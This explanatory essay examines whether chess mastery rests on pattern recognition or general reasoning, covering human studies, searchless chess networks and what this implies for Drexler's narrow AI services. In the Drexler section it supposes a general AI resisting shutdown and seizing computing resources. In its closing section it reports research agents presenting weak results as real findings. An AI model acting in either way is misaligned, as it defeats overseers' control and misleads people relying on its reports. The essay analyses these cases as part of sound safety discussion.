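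The kind of practice seems to matter. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal* (2026) tracks 44,213 players on the website Chess.com, who spent more than 90 per cent of their time playing games. For the same amount of time, activities closer to deliberate practice were associated with 3.61 times as much improvement. The players chose their own activities, so part of the advantage may come from keener players studying more.

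This result could arise whether players have to reason their way to their patterns or learn them through exposure alone. Study usually involves more thought than a quick game, but an hour of study can also show a player many more useful patterns than an hour of games.

### Does it help to be clever?

If players build the library by reasoning, good reasoners should become better players. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. These are the correlations they found:

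| Ability | Players | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | All | 0.24 |
| | Unranked | 0.32 |
| | Ranked | 0.14 |
| | Under 18 | 0.32 |
| | Adults | 0.11 |
| Short-term memory | All | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | All | 0.24 |
| Acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary | All | 0.22 |

In 2018 Burgoyne and colleagues corrected a statistical error. The correction lowered the average correlation from 0.24 to 0.22. The results for fluid reasoning and short-term memory remained reliable, but those for processing speed and acquired knowledge did not.

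A correlation of 0.24 is small. If a group's ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points, a player whose fluid reasoning is one standard deviation above average (about 15 IQ points) should be rated about 50 points higher than one with average fluid reasoning. Skill correlated more strongly with tests that used numbers (0.35) than with tests of visual and spatial ability (0.13), although chess players might expect the ability to visualise to matter most.

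A statistical effect called restriction of range can lower the correlation among ranked players even if general ability matters just as much to them as to weaker players. The lower correlation fits Ericsson's argument that acquired skills gradually take over from general ability, but it does not by itself show that strong players no longer need that ability.

Height is a great advantage in basketball, yet it may predict little about which professional is best, because nearly all professionals are tall. Howard (2009) applies the same reasoning to chess. IQ might correlate strongly with skill among players with IQs from 70 to 130, but hardly at all in a group where everyone's IQ is high. If the original correlation is *r*, and the spread of ability in the selected group is *k* times the original spread, the usual formula for the new correlation is

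*rk* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*k*²).

If the original correlation is 0.50 and the spread in IQ is halved, the correlation falls to 0.28. An extra point of IQ would be worth as many rating points as before, but the players would differ less in IQ, so other causes would account for a larger share of the differences in their ratings.

The formula can also correct for a narrow spread of ratings. In the ranked groups, the standard deviation of ratings averaged 148 points instead of the usual 200. Widening it to 200 raises the correlation for ranked players from 0.14 to only about 0.19, so the narrow spread of ratings explains about a quarter of the gap between ranked and unranked players. A narrow spread of IQ may not explain the rest, because in the five studies that reported IQ, players' scores varied almost as much as the general population's, although they averaged 120.5 rather than 100.

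Selection can distort the results in another way. In one elite group of young players, those with higher IQs were weaker at chess, with a correlation of −0.51. A less intelligent child who gets into such a group must have made up for it somehow, perhaps by practising more. The more intelligent children in the group may therefore have practised less than the others, which could make intelligence look harmful even if it helps every child who takes up chess.

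Comparing ranked with unranked players also confounds rank with age and with the way skill was measured. All the adults were ranked, and most of the young players weren't. Researchers used ratings to measure ranked players' skill and a chess test for nearly all the unranked players. A chess test taken at a desk is more like an intelligence test than a tournament is, and that alone could raise the correlation between intelligence and chess skill among unranked players.

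Gobet and Charness suggest that beginners have to rely on general problem solving, and that knowledge takes over as they improve. If they are right, general ability matters most while the library is small. De Bruin, Kok and colleagues (2014), in *Practice, intelligence, and enjoyment in novice chess players*, followed children through their first chess course and found that IQ and practice each predicted how well they did at the end. The children's IQs covered a normal range, which avoids one of the problems with studying elite groups, but the study had only 21 children. Hess, in *Chess Player Study Shows Intelligence Alone Isn't Enough to Become a Master*, describes a larger study that followed 90 players over their lifetimes and concluded that intelligence and practice are "intertwined".

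Young children reason less well than adults but seem to learn chess better. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which 24 per cent of players who started by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 2 per cent of those who started later. Starting age still predicted ratings after the researchers accounted for the amount of training. Talented or very keen children may simply start sooner, but if reasoning power at the time of learning were the main limit, a late start should be less of a handicap.

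### Fifty-one beginners

Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues studied 51 university students and found that those who recalled real chess positions better tended to have higher estimated ratings. The researchers estimated each student's rating from ten chess puzzles. Their paper, in the *Journal of Sports Sciences*, also compares memory for chess with general abilities. Petrova (2026), in *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players*, describes how the students rebuilt 40 boards, half of them random, after seeing each for five seconds. The students also took tests of visual working memory, mental flexibility, planning and mental rotation of shapes.

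Recall of real positions was the best predictor and explained 35 per cent of the differences in estimated rating. Working memory correlated with rating by itself, but it did not significantly improve the prediction once recall was included. Planning and flexibility did not predict rating.

This fits the idea that even beginners depend on patterns, but it is weak evidence that general ability doesn't matter to them. A study of 51 people will fail to detect a correlation of 0.25 more often than not, and that is the size Burgoyne and colleagues found for short-term memory. University students also vary less in general ability than the whole population, so the problem of restricted range applies here too. Rebuilding a board from memory also takes working memory, so the recall score may already include some of the effect that the separate test was meant to detect. Recall of the random boards would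 be a useful control, because those boards need the same short-term memory but contain few familiar patterns.

The ratings are another limitation, because ten puzzles are a poor substitute for a tournament record and the students solved them without an opponent or the pressure of a real game. Petrova suggests that coaches might teach beginners by having them memorise common positions. The study can't show that this would work, because nobody trained the students' recall to see whether their play improved. There is reason to doubt it, since Ericsson and Harris's novice improved enormously at recall without ever learning to play.

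### Learners who cannot reason

The claim that mastery needs no general cognition covers both building the library and using it, and the evidence is weaker for building it. The modest correlations between intelligence and chess skill show only that *differences* in general ability explain little of the difference in skill among people who play chess. A person of average intelligence can read a chess book, understand a coach's explanation and work out why she lost. If everyone needs these abilities to become a master, and nearly everyone has enough of them, the correlation will be low.

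A better test would be a learner who lacks general reasoning but still becomes a master. Gobet and Charness mention that the psychologist Alfred Cleveland published a game in 1907 by a person he called "mentally feeble" and speculated that intellectual ability might be a poor predictor of chess skill. We can't tell from one game how that person had learned or how much they could have improved with practice. CHREST can't serve as this test because it never learns to play.

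To find out whether exposure is enough, a researcher would need a learner with no general reasoning, which would have to be a machine, as well as a very large number of examples and a way to link each position to a good move.

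## Chess networks that choose moves without search

A chess program can serve as that learner. Many programs have one part that judges moves and positions and another that searches, so a researcher can switch off the search and let the first part play alone. This wasn't possible in the studies of fast games, where grandmasters could still look a few half-moves ahead.

The part of a chess program that judges positions is usually a neural network, which works through a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program shows the network examples and repeatedly changes these numbers slightly to bring its output closer to the right answer. A searchless network picks a move in a single pass through the calculations, with no program exploring later positions.

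### How the network picks a move

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind network with 270 million parameters. To choose White's first move, the program gives the network the starting position and one legal move, such as e2 to e4. The network divides White's chance of winning, from 0 to 100 per cent, into 128 steps and outputs a probability for each. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to a step near 55 per cent and 0.4 to one near 60, the value of the move is 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 60 = 57 per cent. The program repeats this for the other 19 legal moves and plays whichever of the 20 moves has the highest value.

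A policy network needs one pass to choose a move because it gives every legal move a probability at once. A value network evaluates positions, so the program runs it once per legal move, on the position that follows, which amounts to looking one half-move ahead. Researchers call both methods searchless because neither calculates the opponent's replies.

### The same network with and without search

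In 2017 DeepMind compared the strength of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with and without search. The network alone had an Elo rating of about 3,055, and with search it had about 5,185. Taken literally, this gap means the network alone would score one point in roughly 200,000 games against the full program.

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess in a similar way, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on its design. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, which follows moves the network rates highly, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spends more time on lines that score well. The program then plays the move it has explored most often.

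Ruoss and colleagues rated both programs in a tournament, without search and with 400 rounds of search per move:

| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With search, Leela should score about 93 points in a hundred games against the better of its searchless versions. Kasparov's playing strength fell far less when he played whole teams simultaneously, but he could still search a little.

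### Learning from ten million games

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million games from Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion values. At a twentieth of a second per move, this would have taken a single computer about 24 years. The network learned to reproduce these values.

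The network trained by Ruoss and colleagues solved 95 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move. In blitz games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions while programs play on, because programs punish tactical slips more severely, and because ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

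The network was weaker than Stockfish, the engine that produced its training values. At the speed used to produce those values, Stockfish was rated 2713 against programs on the same site. The network should score eight or nine points in a hundred games against it, and Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

The network also had trouble finishing won games. When several moves all fall into the top step of the scale, their scores don't distinguish a quick win from a slow one, and the network may switch between plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the five best moves when all five score above 99 per cent and Stockfish also evaluates them as winning. This happens only when the game is nearly over, so the rating of 2895 includes some help from an engine that searches, but only at that stage.

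The network also depends on search in a more important way, because all its training values came from Stockfish's search. Simon described intuition as the stored result of earlier thinking, which in this case corresponds to Stockfish's search. The networks in AlphaZero and Leela also learned by imitating the moves that search had favoured. These results show that a network can store much of what search finds, but not that it could have learned as much without search.

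Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to improve one of Leela's networks by having it play against itself without search. The best version gained about 17 ± 8 Elo points, but they warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates the gain. The network had already learned from search, so the experiment cannot show how strong it would have become without that training.

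### How they compare with grandmasters and full engines

Later networks are stronger and need less computation. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, designed a network called Chessformer around the geometry of the board, where two squares at opposite ends of a diagonal can be more relevant to each other than adjacent squares are. Its policy version was rated 2347 with about a thirtieth of the computation of Ruoss's largest network, which is rated 2299 on the same scale. Its value version was rated 2385. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, raised these ratings to 2374 and 2466, the highest so far on that scale for networks that play without search.

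Another program has a higher estimated rating, 2593, but it uses search. In *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained a network to place positions with similar winning chances close together in an abstract space. The program prefers moves that lead towards the region where its own side wins. It looks six half-moves ahead and keeps only the three most promising positions at each step. With 35 legal moves per position, it judges about 560 positions per turn, far fewer than an ordinary engine but several times as many as a grandmaster usually examines. Its rating was 2115 when it looked only two half-moves ahead, so search accounts for a large part of its strength.

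The ratings of searchless networks depend heavily on their opponents. Ruoss's largest network is rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against programs. *CHSM8* (2026) rates it at 2505, based on games against Stockfish, and rates Ruoss's medium-sized network higher, at 2584.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because they think it goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings are well above ordinary tournament ratings for players of the same strength, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. The only other reported games against a human are five against a player rated 2100. It is reasonable to say that the best searchless networks play fast chess at master level or higher, but not that they could match a grandmaster who has three minutes per move.

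Chess networks that choose moves without search are much weaker than full engines. In Ruoss's tournament, Stockfish was rated 2935 with 1.5 seconds per position, so even the best Chessformer should score only about six points in a hundred games against it. Engines with more time are stronger still. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, though these come from a computer rating list that uses its own scale.

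The lack of search hurts most in forced checkmates. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6 per cent of mate-in-three puzzles and 58 per cent of mate-in-five puzzles. Puzzle scores are a poor measure of overall strength, because training the network specifically on puzzles helped it solve more of them but lowered its playing rating by 258 points.

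In other positions, a trained network can do better than an enormous search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela defended a seemingly lost position by building a fortress, a set-up that the opponent cannot break through. Their network gave the only saving move a probability of 93 per cent and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the other side as ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show their network at its best, but it demonstrates that recognizing a familiar type of position can reveal something that lies too many moves ahead to calculate.

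Better recognition also makes search more effective, as it does in human players. Monroe and colleagues put the 2026 Chessformer into the full Leela program, which gained more than 100 Elo points. Versions of Leela with such networks won three computer tournaments that included Stockfish.

### Playing well in new positions

To see whether the network had just memorised positions, Ruoss and colleagues checked how many of their test positions had appeared in training. In ordinary games, 14.7 per cent had, mostly from the first few moves. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had, so a lookup table would have failed at nearly all the puzzles.

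This rules out memory for whole positions but not for parts of them. A position nobody has reached before may still contain a castled king, a pinned knight and a familiar pawn chain. A player who knows many patterns can cope with such a position, and so might a network that has learned something similar.

One way to test how much a network relies on familiar patterns is to have it play Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but keeps nearly the same rules. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that Ruoss's largest network falls towards amateur level in this variant. The network therefore seems to have learned much that works only in positions that arise in ordinary chess. Grandmasters also play worse outside their specialism, but their skill drops far less.

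Ruoss and colleagues also compared small networks that had the same number of adjustable values but different numbers of layers, the stages of calculation that a position passes through. The network with two layers solved 55 per cent of the puzzles, and the one with 16 solved 81 per cent, although four layers did worse than two and 32 did no better than 16. The large gain from extra layers is hard to explain if the network only matches patterns directly, but it would make sense if the network builds some judgments on the results of earlier ones.

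### Look-ahead inside a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that Leela's policy network works out later moves before choosing the current one. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A player who calculates would think of the rook move before deciding on the knight move. If the network does something similar, its internal numbers for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

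The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. They altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that the winning move became much weaker. They ran Leela's network on both versions, then replaced its internal values for a single square in the original run with those from the altered run. If this made the network less likely to choose the right move, the original values for that square must have contained information it needed.

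The square of the player's next move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Copying its numbers in layer 10 of 15 divided the odds of the correct move by about 6.6 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Copying the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

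Jenner and colleagues also found a link that often carries information from the later square back to the earlier one. Setting this link to zero changes only one of about 1.5 million numbers of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in probability from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a simple program to predict the player's next move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used numbers from an untrained network.

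This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move when it chooses its current one. But Jenner and colleagues selected hard tactical puzzles, so we can't tell how often this happens in ordinary play. They also followed only one line per puzzle and don't claim to know exactly how the network does it.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar signs of look-ahead for the fifth and seventh half-moves, though much weaker for the seventh. In puzzles with two good lines, interfering with a later square in one line often made the network favour the other, so its choice seems to depend on more than one continuation.

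Cruz admits that these methods can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network could have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as a single pattern, in which case h4 would matter because it is part of that pattern. It is similarly hard to tell whether human masters are planning or recalling a pattern when they recite a familiar mating sequence.

### When rules of thumb win

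Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if its calculations stopped after any given layer. In thousands of puzzles, including some with a checkmate in two, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move.

The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, so look-ahead had not failed. The lost moves were often sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had lost. Strong players missed a better move in much the same way when they saw the smothered mate.

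*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler failure in a newer Leela network. White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 29 per cent and another move, a pawn capture, 36 per cent. If White's own pawn on g2 is removed, the probability of the checkmate rises to 92 per cent, although that pawn is irrelevant to the checkmate. Any program that reliably looked one half-move ahead would play the checkmate in both positions.

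Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to a feature, a small pattern of activity inside the network, that responds to White's pawns. They also found that the 100 features that mattered most for each of the network's two leading moves overlapped by only about 7 per cent on average. Separate groups of patterns seem to support separate moves, much as the patterns recognised by the program CHUMP voted for moves.

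Networks trained on other tasks also use many small rules. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, describes a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network tracked the board with many separate rules, each covering only a few squares. Finding a legal move is much easier than finding a good one, so this result alone is weak evidence about chess. But Sandmann and colleagues also cite work by Nikankin and others, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics and no general method.

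Leela's network therefore probably contains a great many learned patterns and, for some tactical positions, a limited kind of look-ahead. Even with the search program switched off, the network may still do something like a short search.

### Chunks in people and patterns in networks

Some of the networks' patterns closely resemble a chess player's. Monroe and colleagues found features for forks, where one piece attacks two others, and for pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. The networks' information is also tied to particular squares, as human chunks seem to be.

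In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that they had extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were uncommon in human games. They gave four top grandmasters puzzles built from positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind. Four players are too few to rule out that they simply got used to the puzzles, but the result suggests that human experts can use at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

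The networks' features resemble chunks less closely in how they work. A person either retrieves a chunk or doesn't, and can hold only a few at a time, whereas thousands of a network's features can affect a move at once, each active to any degree. No one has found anything in these networks that clearly corresponds to a template with slots.

People also learn from far fewer examples. A player who studied a new position every ten seconds for 10,000 hours would see 3.6 million positions. Ruoss's network trained on about 150 times as many, each labeled with a value for every legal move. Human players must learn more from each position, perhaps because they can ask why a move worked.

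Human experts can decide to think longer when calculation is likely to help, whereas a searchless network uses the same amount of computation to judge a move however difficult the position is.

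## What the human evidence implies for narrow AI systems

A searchless chess network can only play chess. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even very advanced AI could consist of systems with similarly limited jobs. He expected many AI services rather than the single agent with its own goals that most earlier studies had pictured. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others might develop and test new services.

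On the AI safety website Alignment Forum, Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The definition doesn't limit how good the results can be, so a service could translate better than any human. Drexler calls his proposal "comprehensive" AI services because together the services could eventually cover almost any task that people want to automate, including AI research.

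The safety of this plan depends partly on whether superhuman services need general reasoning. Suppose a company asks a system to find as many useful drugs as possible. A system that knows only chemistry will propose molecules, but one that can reason about anything might also work out that it would find more drugs with more computers, and none if somebody switched it off. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown, which its designers never intended. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals would lead to side goals like these, but he argues that bounded goals need not. A system that has to deliver one translation by noon gains little from taking over a data centre. Still, if every superhuman service needed general reasoning, each would contain one of the main ingredients of the agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

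### An argument from expertise

The research on human experts suggests a reason to think that services can do without general reasoning. The argument has four premises:

1. Elite human skill in a domain rests mainly on recognition.
2. The patterns that experts recognise are specific to that domain.
3. Machines can learn larger pattern libraries than people can.
4. Whatever is enough for elite human performance is also enough to go beyond it.

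If all four are true, a service could exceed the best humans at its task without general cognition.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov and could do nothing except play chess, so the argument from human evidence isn't needed for chess. It matters for work such as translation, medicine and fire command, where a machine can't practise by playing millions of games against itself, so its premises have to hold in those fields too.

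### What experts fall back on

The first premise is roughly right about what separates a grandmaster from a club player. Grandmasters still choose good moves most of the time in very fast games. But they play clearly worse than at normal speed, so the premise explains less about the differences between grandmasters.

Outside chess, the reasoning that experts use when recognition isn't enough looks more general. Klein's fire commanders relied on recognition at about four fifths of their decision points, but that figure weights every decision equally. The commander on the overpass thought of the ladder belt only after he had ruled out his standard equipment. An AI service with only his stored patterns would have had nothing to suggest once the rescue strap was ruled out.

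All the experts in these studies could also draw on general cognition, so their results can't show how well a pattern library works alone. This weakens any inference from human experts to machines.

One reply is that general intelligence helps less with unfamiliar cases than it seems to. The crews at the burning oil tank had plenty of it and made little progress until people with the right experience arrived. A service can also pass an unfamiliar case to somebody else, as those crews did.

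Whether it needs to do so depends on how often unfamiliar cases come up. Suppose a service makes mistakes in 1 per cent of familiar cases and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while a human expert makes mistakes in 2 and 20 per cent. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the two make equally many mistakes when

0.01(1 − *u*) + 0.50*u* = 0.02(1 − *u*) + 0.20*u*,

which gives a *u* of about 3 per cent. With fewer unfamiliar cases than that, the service does better overall, even though it is much worse when something new happens. With more, people should keep the expert unless the service can tell which cases to pass on. That is a difficult skill in itself, as the players who found the smothered mate and missed the quicker win discovered.

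### How wide is a domain?

Evidence from chess supports the second premise well, since a player's patterns become less useful even in an unfamiliar opening. But most work lacks the clear boundaries of chess.

To translate "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" into French, a translator has to know whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase, because "trophy" is masculine in French and "suitcase" is feminine. Grammar isn't enough to work this out, and the translator also needs to know that a thing has to be smaller than its container. Other sentences require some knowledge of medicine, law or cricket, so a superhuman translation service would need patterns from nearly every part of life.

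Drexler doesn't deny this. He argues that a system with a bounded task can have broad knowledge, and that extensive knowledge of the world can improve a translation service while its job remains translation. This is sensible, but he gives up part of the argument from expertise. A system with knowledge of suitcases, surgery and contracts is no longer narrow in the way a chess player's library of patterns is, and it may have learned some general reasoning along with the facts. In Drexler's view, the limited job keeps the system safe even when its knowledge is broad.

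### Where the learning happens

Machines can hold larger libraries of patterns than people, since a chess network can train on more positions than anyone could study in a lifetime. Drexler adds that machines can pool their experience, as self-driving cars do when every car benefits from what one encountered. A machine could learn from every fire in a country, far more than a fire commander sees in his own district.

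The training data for Ruoss and colleagues' chess network also included a value for every legal move, while the record of a fire contains only the plan the commander chose. With enough records, a researcher could compare similar fires that crews fought differently, but the comparison could easily mislead because commanders probably choose different plans for fires that differ in ways nobody wrote down.

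Another objection is that learning itself may require general cognition. Human players learn patterns partly by working out why they lost. A machine might also have to learn patterns by reasoning in domains where nobody can supply a value for each action.

Drexler answers that learning and competence are separable. A pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being able to learn it, because its designers already knew how. A finished service could likewise be narrow even if developing it took much general reasoning.

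This moves the general cognition elsewhere without removing it, as Drexler intends. In his 2019 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he writes that "automated service development is general intelligence". A collection of services that can produce a new service for any task is as general as an agent that can learn any task. Drexler hopes the collection will be easier to control, because people decide what it develops and each part has a limited job.

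The separation works best when the job stays the same. If a new kind of battery starts burning in a new way, somebody has to update the fire service, and a service that could learn during the fire would have an advantage. A calculator is a poor model for systems that learn or plan while in use. People usually worry about those systems, according to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, one of several critics of Drexler whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019).

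### Going beyond the best humans

The fourth premise is true of some tasks. Goldberg's formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were modeled on, simply because the formulas were consistent. A machine can therefore outperform inconsistent experts by consistently applying the experts' own patterns.

In chess, consistency isn't enough to play far beyond any human. Even the best networks that don't use search are much weaker than full engines. A larger network might do better, but the known way to reach that level is to combine a network with search.

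So the argument fails if "what is enough" means recognition alone. A modified version can still work, because search is not the same as general cognition. Deep Blue searched extensively but couldn't have played draughts, and the limited look-ahead that researchers found inside Leela's network is also specific to chess pieces and squares. If the premises referred to both recognition and search within the domain, the conclusion about general cognition would still follow for chess.

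This conclusion follows less easily in other fields. Search requires predicting what each action leads to. In chess, the rules determine this exactly, and in circuit design, a simulator can predict it nearly as well. But a program that used search to plan how to fight a fire would have to predict what happens to smoke, old staircases and frightened people. Doing all that reliably would require so much knowledge of how the world works that the program's task would be narrower than its abilities.

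### Accumulated content or a better learner

Whether AI will come as many narrow tools or one general system depends partly on what intelligence consists of. Hanson argued about this for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a single AI system that improves so fast it overtakes the rest of the world.

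Hanson thinks that competence is mostly accumulated content. In *Irreducible Detail*, he argues that intelligence depends on "having many not-fully-general tools". He thinks the brain's abilities come mainly from a large number of powerful modules, many of which it combines for any one task, and that general theories of intelligence leave out most of the detail that matters. This resembles the theory of chunks, although Hanson means tools for thinking, not patterns on a board. If he is right, AI should improve through many separate additions from many companies, and we should expect something like Drexler's services.

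Yudkowsky puts much more weight on architecture, the basic design of the system that learns. He points out that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees and attributes much of the difference to a better design. Hanson replies that the better design mainly gave humans culture, which let them accumulate knowledge, and that such a gain could happen only once.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that DeepMind's Go program proved him right when he told Hanson that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, had a simpler design than earlier versions, and was superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky admits that AlphaGo isn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system. But he argues that if progress really depended on many companies contributing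 special components, even a Go program shouldn't have been developed this way.

Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple tools that produced superhuman results, such as methods for sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most software still solves problems with complicated combinations of tools, and he expected any system that could do most of the jobs in an economy to do so too.

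Both of them are partly right about Go. AlphaGo Zero replaced human content with its own, which it produced in three days, and the trained network holds so much of it that it plays strongly even without search. This shows that a good general method can accumulate knowledge very quickly when the rules provide unlimited practice and a clear result. Yudkowsky's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that knowledge has to build up slowly through human culture, but weak against the idea that skill consists mostly of knowledge.

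Events since then also partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Large language models use one fairly simple design for an enormous range of tasks, and Yudkowsky has said that even he was surprised by how little complexity this took. But the models learn from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated content Hanson had in mind.

The critics whom Hanson quotes expected this sort of unification. Shah argued that training one system to do a whole task usually works better than assembling one from designed parts. He expected services to come first and a single agent to outperform them later at most tasks. Another critic observed that if many services need similar abilities, building those abilities once is more efficient. Hanson compared this expectation with the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists have found that a firm gains from doing a job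 itself, rather than buying from others, mainly when the job needs close coordination with its other work.

So far the critics have been more accurate about AI development. Companies train large general models and adapt them to many jobs, so a translation tool and a coding tool may be the same model with different instructions. Drexler's description better fits how people use these models, since they often ask for one bounded piece of work.

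### What general models have shown

General-purpose models now also produce new mathematics, including proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during testing the models solved two open problems in black hole physics. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting the known proof in a form that a computer can check line by line.

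These models weren't built as narrow mathematical services, so their success shows that broad training is one route to superhuman results, but not that it is the only one. Concluding that it is would be as wrong as concluding from Deep Blue's win over Kasparov that every future chess program must use Deep Blue's methods.

The success of general models still matters in practice for Drexler's proposal. If one general model can do the work of a thousand narrow ones at a lower cost, few companies will build the narrow ones, even if they are possible. Anyone who did would need another reason, such as safety.

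### Work without a quick answer

Success in mathematics may depend on feedback as much as on generality. A program can check whether a proof is valid. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

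The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

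Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the question. The models are also no longer the best. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much has changed since. It measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project, such as an animation or an architectural design, at least as well as the professional whom a client paid for it. The first four figures come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the others from Anthropic's release:

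| | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index appeared in 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The model that failed at research scored 8.3 per cent here, and Fable 5.2 scores five times as much. Some of the increase comes from better software around the models, which gives them tools and keeps them working. But human judges compare every project with a professional's work, and no program can score an animation the way it checks a proof. The increase therefore suggests that AI can also improve where verification isn't automatic.

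AI results on professional work are still far from those in mathematics. Fable 5.2 falls short of the human professional on nearly three projects in five. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Feedback probably explains a good part of this difference. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition seem to apply to machines too, because a network can learn which actions work only if something in its training distinguishes good results from bad ones. Mathematics and programming provide that feedback millions of times over, but research doesn't, and even human judges of research are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when a leading AI conference had separate committees review the same papers. A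 second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A model trained on such decisions would get very noisy feedback.

Other details in the experiment don't fit this explanation so well. While they worked, the agents got dozens of AI-written reviews that covered many of the problems human reviewers later found, but they mostly responded by adding caveats. They left the rest of their budget unused, even though they could see how much remained. They also ignored a strict page limit, although page count is as easy to verify as anything in mathematics. These look more like failures to keep track of a long project than the result of missing feedback.

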